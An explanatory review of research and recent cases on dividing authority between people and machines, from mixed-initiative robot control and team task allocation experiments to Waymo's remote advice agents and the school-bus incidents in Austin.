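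The switcher already waited at least a couple of seconds between changes, but this did not prevent the conflicts because reading a sign or getting past a box takes longer.

Practice can make operators more willing to accept a switch. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) describes a later simulation with 20 people, in which those using mixed initiative trusted and understood the robot more as they completed more runs. But their task was to drive to a victim and back, which gave them little reason to depart from the planned route. More trust would not have helped the operator who wanted to read the sign, because the switcher had the wrong destination.

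### Negotiating the transfer

Chiou and colleagues suggested that the operator and the software could negotiate a switch instead of overriding each other. The operator could then refuse to give up control mid-manoeuvre, and the software could insist in a critical situation. In *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*, Rothfuß (2022) developed a method for this negotiation and worked with Chiou to test it.

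In this kind of negotiation, each party gives every option a value and has a minimum value it will accept, which falls over time. The first party whose minimum drops to the value of the other's proposal gives way. A person does not consciously calculate any of this, so the software has to estimate the operator's willingness to concede from their behaviour.

Suppose, for illustration, that the operator wants manual control and values autonomous driving at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The software favours autonomous driving and values manual driving at 0.6. Both minimums start at 1 and fall by 0.1 per second. The software's minimum reaches 0.6 after four seconds, but the operator's would take six to reach 0.4, so the operator keeps control. If the robot were heading for a hole, the software might value manual driving at only 0.1. Its minimum would take nine seconds to fall that far, so the operator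 would concede first, after six. By then, a robot moving at 0.4 metres per second, the top speed in the 2019 simulation, would have travelled 2.4 metres. Urgent cases need faster concessions or a way to skip the negotiation.

Negotiation theory usually relies on a deadline to bring about agreement, but some technical tasks have no natural deadline, as Schneider, Rothfuß and Hohmann point out in *Negotiation-based cooperative planning of local trajectories*. They developed their method for a robot that accompanies patients to examination rooms. Instead of relying on a deadline, the software in *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning* (2024) concedes more to a stubborn person and less to a compliant one. This should avoid a long stalemate, but it rewards persistence whether or not the person is right.

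Rothfuß's test used a simulated search-and-rescue site with six areas set up to study conflicts over control. With negotiation, the operator and the software avoided the conflicts that the 2019 switcher had caused, and neither needed permanent priority over the other. The robot also had fewer collisions, and operators found the system less intrusive. The drop in collisions matters because software can avoid conflict by always giving in, as it can with steering.

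### Ranked rules and better predictions

In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) kept the direct switch but restricted when the software could use it. Their system assesses the operator's state and intentions and the robot's progress, then applies seven rules in a fixed order of importance to decide whether to switch.

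The order of the rules matters when two of them conflict. One rule might leave control with an operator who is in the middle of a manoeuvre, while another gives control to the robot if the operator has turned away. An operator who turns to answer a colleague while steering the robot through a doorway meets both conditions. Without a ranking, the software would have no consistent way to choose, so the designer decides in advance which consideration matters more.

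In simulation, 13 people drove the robot with both the 2019 switcher and the new framework. The average number of conflicts fell from 9.9 with the switcher to 4.8 with the framework. Panagopoulos and colleagues report significantly fewer collisions too, although the printed p-value of 0.23 would not be significant and is probably a misprint for 0.023. The framework cannot rule out conflict, because the operator can still reverse any switch. Its rules rank reasons for the software to act, and neither party has the final say in every case.

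Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, tried to improve the software's judgement without changing anyone's authority. Their switcher divides the route into sections and looks up the hazards in the next one, such as rough ground or sensor noise. It then predicts a score for how well the robot will function there in each mode and chooses the higher-scoring mode. The 2019 switcher can respond only after progress has suffered.

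Ramesh and colleagues told participants that the software had the same authority as they did and that neither was ultimately in charge. They compared the two switchers using data from 14 people in a simulated arena, and counted a conflict whenever an operator reversed the software's switch within two seconds. Conflicts fell from an average of 6.4 with the 2019 switcher to 2.2 with the predictive one. The figure from operators' own reports fell from 3.9 to 1.7. Nine people preferred the predictive switcher and one preferred the older version.

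Authority was the same in both conditions, so a precedence rule cannot explain the improvement. Better information probably explains much of it, but the researchers supplied that information themselves, marking the sections by hand and programming in the hazards. The experiment therefore does not show that a robot could recognise them in an unfamiliar building. The predictive switcher also left the operator driving for 45% of the run, compared with 36% for the older one, so operators may have objected less partly because they had control for longer.

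With the extra driving, operators took 10.4 seconds on average to answer each question in a secondary task, up from 7.9, and they did not finish the drive any faster. The one person who preferred the older switcher said that its silly mistakes were easy to spot, while the predictive one might make "smarter mistakes that are harder to detect". An operator may stop objecting because the software has improved, or because its remaining errors look reasonable.

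### A model of when authority should change

Even a switcher with perfect knowledge of the hazards would have to decide whether a handover was worth the disruption. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, August 2026) proposes a mathematical model for this decision that compares the expected future cost of leaving one party in control with the expected cost of switching to the other.

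Let $V_A$ be the expected remaining cost if the robot drives itself and $V_H$ the expected remaining cost if the person drives. Costs could include delay, energy use or poor control. Each switch costs the person $h$, which covers the mental effort of changing tasks, and costs the robot $a$. While the robot is driving, $p$ is the probability that the person asserts control when the robot has not offered it. A tired or very trusting operator would have a low $p$.

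In this invented example, a robot driving itself has reached some rubble. The expected remaining cost is 100 if it carries on and 60 if the operator drives. The switching costs are $h = 20$ and $a = 15$.

| Choice while the robot is driving | Expected cost | Alert operator ($p = 0.7$) | Distracted operator ($p = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the robot in control | $V_A$ | 100 | 100 |
| Rely on the operator to take over unprompted | $pV_H + (1-p)V_A + h$ | 92 | 104 |
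| Agree on a handover | $V_H + h + a$ | 95 | 95 |

For the alert operator, the second row is $0.7 \times 60 + 0.3 \times 100 + 20 = 92$. The plan with the lowest total is for the robot to make no request and let the operator step in. For the distracted operator, that plan has a higher total than leaving the robot in control, because the operator will probably not act, so the robot should request a handover instead.

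An unprompted takeover can be the cheapest choice only if

$$p \geq \frac{h}{h+a},$$

which is about 0.57 here. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that designers estimate $p$ from how often an operator has intervened before, then alert those who fall below the threshold. Such an estimate needs care, since an operator who rarely intervenes may simply have had little to correct.

The person has superior authority in the model, so they can take control from the robot without its agreement, but the robot can take control from them only if they agree. In the example, the operator should keep driving once in control, because continuing has a cost of 60 and handing back would have a cost of $100 + 20 + 15 = 135$. If an urgent radio call then made the operator drive so badly that $V_H$ rose to 150, handing back would be better, but the robot could not take control without the operator's agreement.

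The model treats this last case as easy because it assumes both parties want to minimise the same total cost and will therefore agree. But a real operator absorbed in a radio call may not respond. The operator reading the hazard sign in the 2019 experiment was also pursuing a destination the robot did not have, so the two would have calculated different costs. Someone has to decide what counts as a good result before the model can work out when to switch.

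Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone descending to a target height, with a second controller standing in for the human. Its average cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 for constant human control and 45.6 for constant autonomy. These are reductions of 6% and 11%. The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which do not match its own results. A simple rule that gave control to the human whenever the drone strayed too far from its target did worst, at 55.3, so badly timed switching can do worse than never switching. The simulation supplied the correct value of $p$ at every step, so nobody yet knows how much of the reduction would remain with a real operator.

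### What a rule of precedence can settle

A strict rule about who prevails would not fix the cause of the disagreement, which is that the software has the wrong destination. If the operator always prevailed, the operator trying to read the hazard sign would press the button once and keep control, ending the back-and-forth. But if the software could request control, it might interrupt repeatedly. If the software always prevailed, the operator might never get close enough to read the sign.

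Removing the cause requires the operator and the software to exchange information. For example, the operator could mark the sign as a new destination, and the software could explain why it is trying to switch. Ramesh's result supports this approach, since conflicts fell by about two thirds without a precedence rule. The remaining conflicts still need a rule, as they do in shared steering.

The operator-only arrangement in the 2019 experiment with the real robot comes closest to testing strict human precedence. The software could not switch, so conflicts over switching were impossible, and this arrangement had the fastest average time. Some participants thought the software's help was redundant because they could easily press the button themselves. But Chiou and colleagues argue that mixed initiative is most valuable when the radio link fails or the operator becomes incapacitated, and neither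 of their experiments included those situations.

A robot that always waits for a person has a similar weakness. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a system for coordinating teams of robots, a robot suspends its mission planning at certain measurement sites until the operator supplies a suitable position. This gives an expert a clear role in a decision that needs expertise, but the measurement has to wait if the expert is busy with another robot.

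Which one has priority could instead depend on the circumstances. The operator's commands might take priority during active driving, and the robot might take over after ten seconds without a command, but only to stop or return to a safe place. This rule would handle the failed link without letting the software interrupt someone reading a sign. But the robot could still misread the situation, because an operator who has stopped to study the camera picture also sends no commands, and after ten seconds the robot would drive away.

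## Who plans and assigns the work in teams of people and machines

With one robot, the main question was whether the operator or the software should drive. In a team, someone also has to decide the order of jobs and who does each one. A poor plan can leave one worker idle while two others wait for the same workbench.

The most direct test of the claim that clear roles avoid conflict would assign these tactical decisions separately from the operational ones. The person, the machine or both could make the decisions at each level, which gives nine combinations to compare. No such experiment has come to light. Researchers often instead describe teams by the work each member does. The review *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) sorts the roles that people and AI systems play in experiments into kinds such as solving well-defined problems, physical action, advising others and managing others.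 Two AI systems that manage others could still differ in whether a person can overrule them.

### A factory in which the products find their own way

The closest research on this question is Marie-Pierre Pacaux-Lemoine's work on manufacturing. *Designing intelligent manufacturing systems through Human-Machine Cooperation principles* (Pacaux-Lemoine, Trentesaux and colleagues, 2017) describes factories so autonomous that people are unaware of what the machines are doing, yet may have to step in when a machine breaks down or the system deadlocks. The paper proposes keeping people involved to varying degrees, supported by an assistance system.

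In *From Human-Human to Human-Machine Cooperation in Manufacturing 4.0* (2021), Habib, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues built a partly simulated factory with all three levels of planning. At the strategic level, a manager supplies a plan of which products to make and how many of each. At the tactical level, a human supervisor turns the plan into orders and revises it when something goes wrong. At the operational level, the products route themselves between manufacturing robots on shuttles. Each robot emits a digital signal whose strength depends on its queue and its condition, and a stronger signal attracts more products.

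The supervisor can influence these choices without making them. If a robot is using too much power, for example, the supervisor can weaken its signal or postpone the products that need it. The supervisor is needed because the self-organising products cannot guarantee that the factory will meet its target, and a limit on total energy use is hard to build into their behaviour.

The experiment kept this clear division by level and varied the number of people doing the human part. In one arrangement, a single participant managed production and used two mobile robots, which could drive themselves or follow remote commands, to supply the other robots with raw materials. In the other, one person managed production, another managed supplies and a third wrote an analysis of how the work was going.

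The teams made 7.04 products on average, compared with 6.80 for people working alone, and exceeded the energy limit by about a third less. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Habib and colleagues conclude that teamwork improves performance by saving energy. They also report lower physical demand in teams in their abstract, while their table shows a significant increase. Participants' answers to questions about detecting conflicts, managing conflicts and managing authority did not differ significantly between the two conditions. People in teams gave higher ratings for controlling the shuttles, but that was one of eleven items and only just reached significance, so the difference could be chance.

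Habib and colleagues compare a good team to an orchestra, in which every musician has to know their place and their part, but their results give this idea little support. Even a large improvement would have been hard to interpret, because the teams had three people to do the work of one.

### Letting a robot assign the jobs

*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) varied how one part of tactical planning was split between person and machine. Twenty-four people each worked under three arrangements in a small workshop that assembled a Lego model from eight kits of parts. The team had to fetch and inspect each kit before building it. It consisted of the participant, a wheeled robot that could only fetch, and an assistant, played by a researcher, who could fetch and build.

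The team had to follow several rules borrowed from factories. Two workers could not use the same station at once, there were only two stations for fetching, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. The robot always decided the order of the jobs. Only the choice of who did each job changed hands:

| Who assigned the jobs | Time to plan (seconds) | Time to assemble (seconds) |
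|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 | 582 |
| The participant chose their own jobs, and the robot assigned the rest | 108 | 564 |
| The robot | 30 | 520 |

The scheduling problem was to keep the busiest worker's load as small as possible:

$$\min_{A}\ \max_{w} \sum_{j} C_{w,j}\,A_{w,j}.$$

Here $C_{w,j}$ is the time that worker $w$ needs for job $j$, and $A_{w,j}$ is 1 if that worker gets the job and 0 if not. The robot took 120 seconds to fetch a kit. Suppose a person takes 60 seconds, and the two have four kits to fetch. An even split gives the robot 240 seconds of work. If the person fetches three kits and the robot one, the person works for 180 seconds and the robot for 120, which is the best possible split.

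A balanced split of the work can still fail if two workers need the same station at the same time. So the robot's program simulated the work to put the jobs in order, and before committing to each job, it checked that the team could still meet its deadlines. It did this 25 times and kept the best schedule. A participant could hardly do this with a pen and a list of everyone's working times.

Having the robot plan instead of the participant saved 347 seconds, but 285 of them came from faster planning. Assembly was only 62 seconds, or about 11%, faster. Each person planned only once in each arrangement, so practice might narrow the gap.

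Gombolay and colleagues expected people to prefer the middle arrangement, which left them some control. Instead, participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned everything, and least willing if they had to assign everything themselves. Some disagreed, and one wrote that there is "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". Others suggested letting the robot assign the jobs and people override it.

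When participants chose jobs for themselves, they took on 11 to 12% more work than the robot would have given them. Gombolay and colleagues relate this to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take. That explanation is not fully convincing, because the participants could see everyone's measured times. They may instead have trusted the robot less or enjoyed the work more.

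A follow-up experiment replaced the robot with a human co-leader, who worked at the same pace and pretended to write schedules that the same program produced. People rated this co-leader as more trustworthy and more appreciative than the robot. Their preference for giving up authority largely disappeared, with significant differences on only two questions. People's willingness to let a robot plan may therefore depend on what they expect of robots, and those expectations have probably changed since 2015.

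Preferences also differ from task to task. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (Salikutluk et al., 2024) cites a study in which people could choose how much autonomy to give a system that switched their electricity tariff. Half moved up to partial autonomy, the other half stayed at the lowest setting, and nobody chose full autonomy. The paper also cites interviews about responding to cyberattacks, in which people wanted more control when the stakes were high. Gombolay's participants were students and young professionals in a 90-minute session, and they were not at risk of losing their jobs to the robot.

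All three of Gombolay's arrangements had clear roles. Even in the middle one, the participant finished choosing jobs before the robot assigned the rest, so they never competed over the same job. The experiment therefore cannot show whether shared control causes conflict, but it does show that work can take longer when a clear role goes to the wrong party.

The robot had an advantage here because its model contained everything that mattered. Models of real workplaces often leave something out, such as a colleague's sore wrist or a customer who will accept a late delivery. Gombolay and colleagues cite research on planning aircraft carrier deck operations, in which veterans using rules of thumb sometimes outperformed an optimising program.

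### One operator in charge, or a role for each member

The strongest evidence for clear roles comes from a doctoral study in psychology completed in 2019. Twenty-four people used a control station for several simulated unmanned vehicles defending a base. Some had a human teammate, and others had an autonomous system as a teammate. Each participant tried an operator-driven arrangement, in which they supervised the teammate, and a role-driven arrangement, in which the two divided the mission by role and worked as a team. They tried both arrangements in simpler and more complex missions.

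The role-driven teams did better on every measure of performance and had a lower workload. Performance was the same with a human teammate as with an autonomous one, although people communicated more with human teammates and rated them more trustworthy and reliable.

This is a better test than the factory experiment because the same people tried both arrangements. But it compared clear roles with supervisory control, in which the operator is plainly in charge, so it tested two ways of assigning authority. The difference might be due entirely to the extra work of directing a teammate while doing other tasks. The study supports giving a capable teammate its own area of work, but it doesn't show that two parties sharing a decision would have done worse.

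### Clear roles when the jobs overlap

Dividing a mission by role works best when one member's choices rarely affect the other's. Often they do, which makes the members interdependent. For example, two cooks may each have their own dish, but if one takes the only large pan, the other has to change the menu.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested what happens when designers ignore this. A person and a software agent each moved a figure through nine rooms on a screen, looking for coloured blocks to deliver in a set order. Neither could see the other, and each could see only the blocks in the room it was in. The agent never made a mistake in the tasks it was given. Twenty-four students tried four versions, which gave the agent increasing autonomy:

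| Version | What the person decided for the agent | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each basic action, such as entering a room | Nothing |
| 2 | Larger actions, such as delivering a block | How to carry them out |
| 3 | Which colour to find or deliver | Where to look for it |
| 4 | Only that it should start | Everything else |

In versions 1 to 3, the person kept the tactical plan but left more of the details to the agent with each version. In version 4, the agent made the tactical decisions too. This version demanded the least of the person, but participants found it the hardest to follow because the agent reported only that it had finished.

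Coordination was worse in version 4. The person and the agent both carried blocks of the same colour, which wasted effort and almost never happened in the other versions. The agent also blocked the person from entering a room far more often. Players lost ten blocks in the whole experiment by dropping them in a corridor or delivering them out of order. Five were lost in version 4 and three in version 1, where giving so many commands probably overloaded people.

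The effect on speed is much less certain. Average completion times were shortest at an intermediate level of autonomy, but the differences were not significant. Times varied by about 160 seconds from one run to the next, while duplicated work added about 30. Johnson and colleagues point out that 83% of participants did not get their fastest time in version 4, but with four versions, chance alone would produce 75%. The experiment therefore shows that autonomy without coordination wastes effort, but not that it slows the team down.

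In version 4, the person and the agent each had sole control of their own figure, so their roles were clear for every movement and they could not have a conflict over control in the usual sense. They still got in each other's way because nobody had decided who would fetch the next red block, a tactical decision that linked their movements.

A fixed rule could assign that decision, for instance by giving the agent every second block. This would prevent duplicated trips but would also send the agent across the map for a block lying next to the person. Johnson and colleagues argue for designing the agent's autonomy around its dependence on others from the start. In this game, a short message such as "fetching red" might have been enough. The researchers had deliberately left such messages out, so the problem they found has more to do with the agents' silence than with their autonomy.

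This also explains why autonomy did no such damage in Gombolay's workshop. The robot's program planned the work of all three team members, signalled each when to start a job and received a message when they had finished. Johnson's agent planned only for itself. A machine with broad authority over a plan may cause less friction than one with narrow authority, as long as its plan includes everyone and they can see their part in it.

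### Autonomy that changes with the situation

Teams can also handle interdependence by changing who decides what during the work. With adaptive autonomy, a machine acts alone in some situations and asks or waits in others. Salikutluk and colleagues tested this in a computer game set in an office, where a person and an agent sorted deliveries of books and documents. Only the person could pick up documents and only the agent could provide their labels, so they had to cooperate. Either of them could do some of the other jobs.

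The agent had four fixed levels of autonomy, which differed in how much it could do unprompted. Suppose the doorbell rings for a delivery while the agent is throwing away rubbish. With no autonomy, the agent ignores the bell. With low autonomy, it asks the person what to do. With moderate autonomy, it suggests answering the door and waits for confirmation. With high autonomy, it answers the door and tells the person.

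The adaptive agent used rules to move between these levels. If it was confident about which colour label the person needed, it brought the label. If it was unsure, it asked. The choice also depended on how serious a mistake would be, whether the person or the agent was better at the job, and whether the person would have to change their own behaviour. Even the adaptive agent could only suggest such a change.

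A pilot study had shown that confidence mattered, because an agent with high autonomy sometimes offered blue labels to people handling green documents, which confused and annoyed them. People did not always welcome good advice either. When the agent proposed a better way to divide the jobs, one participant said it "should first finish its task". Others were irritated when it suggested what they were already about to do.

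In the main experiment, ten people worked with each kind of agent, for three rounds of eight minutes:

| Agent's autonomy | Average score | Average number of commands from the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 206.0 | 30 |
| Low | 197.4 | 31 |
| Moderate | 203.3 | 19 |
| High | 210.9 | 16 |
| Adaptive | 220.0 | 17.5 |

Salikutluk and colleagues conclude that teams performed best with the adaptive agent, which had the highest average score, but none of the differences in score were significant. The adaptive agent led the highly autonomous one by less than 10 points, the value of two shelved books or completed folders, while scores within each group typically varied by more than 30 points. If the true gap between adaptive autonomy and no autonomy were 14 points, as in the table, researchers would need roughly 100 people in each group for a good chance of detecting it.

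The one significant difference in results was that teams accepted more deliveries with the adaptive and the highly autonomous agents, probably because those agents could answer the door without asking. This supports letting an agent act alone when waiting would mean missing an opportunity. But a fixed rule that the agent always answers the door might have worked as well, without adaptive autonomy.

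In all of these versions, the person's command prevailed, though an agent with moderate, high or adaptive autonomy could question it once. Adaptive autonomy therefore doesn't have to make it unclear who has final authority. In the 2019 experiments, control of the robots also shifted between the software and the operator depending on the situation, but either could overrule the other indefinitely.

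People have to keep track of what an adaptive agent will do next. Salikutluk and colleagues used four levels because they thought people would struggle to follow the ten levels of an older scale. The 2025 review *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* uses the term "role fluidity" for the ability to change roles as the task requires. It argues that fluidity can make a team's way of working clearer or cause conflict, depending on how the team manages it. Disputes about who does what can also become personal if nobody deals with them early. The review leaves open how AI agents affect people's shared understanding of the work.

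### What an overseer can change, and how often

Overseers can have very different powers over machines that do the same task with the same skill. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) compares four arrangements in which a participant monitors four agents on a simulated surveillance mission. The agents always detect objects, and someone has to mark each object on a map as friendly, neutral or hostile.

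- **Manual.** The person identifies every object without help.
- **Advice.** The agent suggests an identification, and the person decides.
- **Consent.** The agent marks the object, and the person confirms or changes the mark before it takes effect.
- **Veto.** The agent's mark takes effect unless the person changes it.

The choice between consent and veto matters when the overseer can't check everything. Suppose the agents mark 100 objects on a map and get 10 wrong, spread evenly. The overseer reviews 60 and corrects every mistake among them. If each mark needs the overseer's consent, the map shows 60 correct marks and lacks the other 40 objects. If marks stand unless the overseer vetoes them, the map shows all 100, of which 4 are wrong.

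Which map is better depends on the use. A gap in the map may be harmless if the mission can wait, but one hostile vehicle marked as friendly could be fatal. If the overseer confirms everything without looking, both maps contain 10 wrong marks. In the advice mode, the person still decides, but someone in a hurry may copy the suggestion just as carelessly.

Consent also takes a lot of staff time. It was the most common strategy at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster robots run by a US defence research agency. Gombolay and colleagues cite an analysis by the roboticist Robin Murphy, who found that supervisors typically reviewed and approved a small set of actions at each step. When a robot's autonomy failed, the teams went back to controlling it by hand. Murphy was concerned about how many operators each robot needed.

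An overseer who can change every action may micromanage, making choices that the machine could have made equally well. In the office game, people gave the highly autonomous agent an average of 16 commands, even though it could find its own next job. Some commands probably corrected the agent, for example when it had misjudged the colour of a label, but others may have told it to do what it was already about to do. Researchers cannot separate useful oversight from interference by counting commands. They would have to compare each command with the agent's own next choice and see which led to a better result.

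In the block-carrying game, the agent spent much more time waiting for its next command when people had to direct every action than when it ran itself. Yet the person and agent together entered about as many rooms, delivered about as many blocks and took roughly as long to finish in every version. When the agent was constantly busy, it often spent its time on the wrong block.

Participants most liked version 3, in which they picked the colours and the agent searched the rooms. This let them set the tactical plan without handling the operational details. Sixty-three percent also thought it performed best, against 17% for the fully autonomous version. One participant's reason for preferring it was "automatic, but still have control".

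## Driverless taxis and the people who advise them remotely

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to approve or correct its driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs thousands of these taxis in US cities and has remote staff, called agents, who advise the cars. The car drives and the agents answer questions it sends them, so the roles are about as clearly divided as in any system now in use.

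### How a car gets advice

Waymo described this arrangement in *Fleet response* (2024) and in more detail in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), who had asked seven companies about their remote staff. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request for advice, sometimes even if it could confidently continue without it. The request goes to an available remote agent certified for that kind of question. Agents do not watch particular cars and wait to step in.

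The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the footage. Most exchanges are questions and answers, but an agent can also propose where the car should go:

| Situation | What the agent can do | What the car still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cones in an unusual pattern | Tell the car which lane they close | How to drive past them |
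| A blocked lane | Request a particular lane | Whether and when to move over |
| A truck stuck in a narrow street | Propose a path, even one using a private driveway | Whether and when to follow it |

The car keeps control while it waits for a remote agent's reply, and Waymo says the car usually resolves the question before anyone replies. The car can also reject the advice. In one of Waymo's videos, the car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. An agent who proposes a path takes part in tactical planning, but the car makes every operational decision, such as when to brake.

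Waymo says only that its agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. In *Advice, not control* (2026), it put the number of agents on duty worldwide at about 70 on 17 February 2026, for 3,000 cars making over 400,000 trips a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. Even if all 70 worked without a pause, they would have less than two minutes for each trip. About half of the agents are in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in the Philippines. These figures may soon be out of date, since Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026).

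The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey complains in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their agents help. Waymo reports only that requests per mile have fallen. At its competitor Motional, the share of remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% now. As the software learns to handle the easy cases, the questions that still reach a person are likely to be harder.

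### Advice compared with remote driving

In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes the car, so communication delay matters a great deal. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 for those abroad. If a remote driver had the longer delay in both directions, a car travelling at 30 mph would cover 6.7 metres between filming a hazard and receiving the driver's command, not counting the driver's reaction time. At 10 mph it would cover 2.2 metres.

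Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established a similar threshold for advice, but still treats the extra delay to the Philippines as a safety risk. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference when a person takes several seconds to answer a question. Those several seconds are the bigger problem, because a child can step off the kerb in that time. The car therefore has to check its surroundings again before acting on the answer, and Waymo says its cars do this.

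Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only if the car is stationary or barely moving and its software grants them access. They can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a much more limited tool for a car stranded beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

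If no one can drive a taxi remotely, someone may have to move it in person when it blocks the way. Axios reported in *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and a police officer had to get in and move it. Tesla says it uses remote driving partly so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

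A remote agent can do even less about an imminent crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica, California, braked without an agent's help but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a remote agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, doubts that "advice" adequately describes the agents' role. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he calls them drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. An agent never operates the brakes, but a one-word answer from the agent can determine whether the car stays where it is.

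### The school-bus investigations

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Waymo after a media report that one of its cars had not done so. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street and turned left across the front of a stopped bus, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria that the car or an agent uses to determine that the car may proceed.

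Waymo traced a series of these incidents to a software release in August 2025, which changed how its cars predict what others will do (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars are designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its signals were still active. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Its explanation involves no remote agents. Agents who respond only to requests offer little protection against mistakes in cases that the software does not flag as doubtful.

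An incident on 12 January 2026 did involve an agent. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it, based partly on video. Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and there was no crash.

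The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this account, and it does not explain why the agent gave that answer. Markey's office writes that the car relied on the incorrect information. The order of events makes this likely, but the NTSB reports only the order. The office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence or was looking at outdated video, and the NTSB's account answers neither question. The office's main complaint about licences concerns the staff in the Philippines, but this agent was in Michigan.

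The NTSB began investigating another Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, but gives no figure for how many involved an agent's answer.

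In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says that none of the events under investigation involved a collision and that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers often pass school buses illegally. Waymo says they do so more than 10,000 times a year in Austin, and five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. A fair comparison would require knowing how many buses each group encountered.

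The school district had already asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and according to the district, Waymo refused. Setting that limit would have been a strategic decision, and neither the car nor the remote agent would have had to determine whether a bus's signals were on.

### A wrong answer that meets no resistance

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its taxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". But a car can check guidance only against its own sensors and software. If the sensors detect a cyclist in a path that an agent proposes, the car has good reason to wait. It has much less to check the guidance against when the agent is answering a question that the car's software could not settle.

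On East Oltorf Street, a check for obstacles might have found the lane past the bus clear. Driving down it would still have been illegal, because its legality depended on the fact that the agent had got wrong. A driver who shares a steering wheel with automation can at least feel the wheel push back when the two disagree. Here the roles were clear, but there was no sign of a conflict to stop the car.

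To keep its agents accurate, Waymo measures their correctness and response times, reviews samples of their work, and withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. Agents must requalify every six months. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme's training and practices. Most of these measures prevent the next mistake or correct the agent after the car has already moved. Waymo has kept the number of requests confidential. Without that number and the share of wrong answers, outsiders cannot tell how many violations the agents prevent for each one they cause.

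### Letting the car object

A car could treat the agent's answer as one more piece of evidence and weigh it against its own. Let $O$ be the odds, on the car's evidence alone, that the bus's signals are active, and let $e$ be the probability that an agent answers such a question wrongly. After a "No", the odds become

$$O' = O \times \frac{e}{1-e}.$$

Suppose agents are wrong 2% of the time. If the car's initial estimate was a 60% chance that the signals are active, an agent's "No" lowers the odds from 1.5 to about 0.03, which is a 3% chance. If the initial estimate was 95%, the chance after the "No" is still 28%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a car with strong evidence of its own should not drive off after a single "No".

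Even 3% may be too high. If wrongly passing a school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should proceed only when the chance that passing is wrong is below about 0.1%. A "No" from a second agent would lower the 3% to about 0.06%, which is low enough. It would lower the 28% only to 0.8%, so the car should keep waiting. This assumes that the two agents make mistakes independently, which may not be true if both are looking at the same unclear video.

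Splitting the question in two could also help. A "No" to "Is this a school bus with active signals?" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. With separate answers, the software could compare each one with what it had detected.

An objection would bring back some conflict, because the car's software and the agent would then have reached different decisions about whether to move. The remote robots described earlier needed rules to stop the operator and the software from repeatedly reversing each other. The rule for a stopped car can be simpler. It moves only if both decisions are to move, so a dispute only causes a delay.

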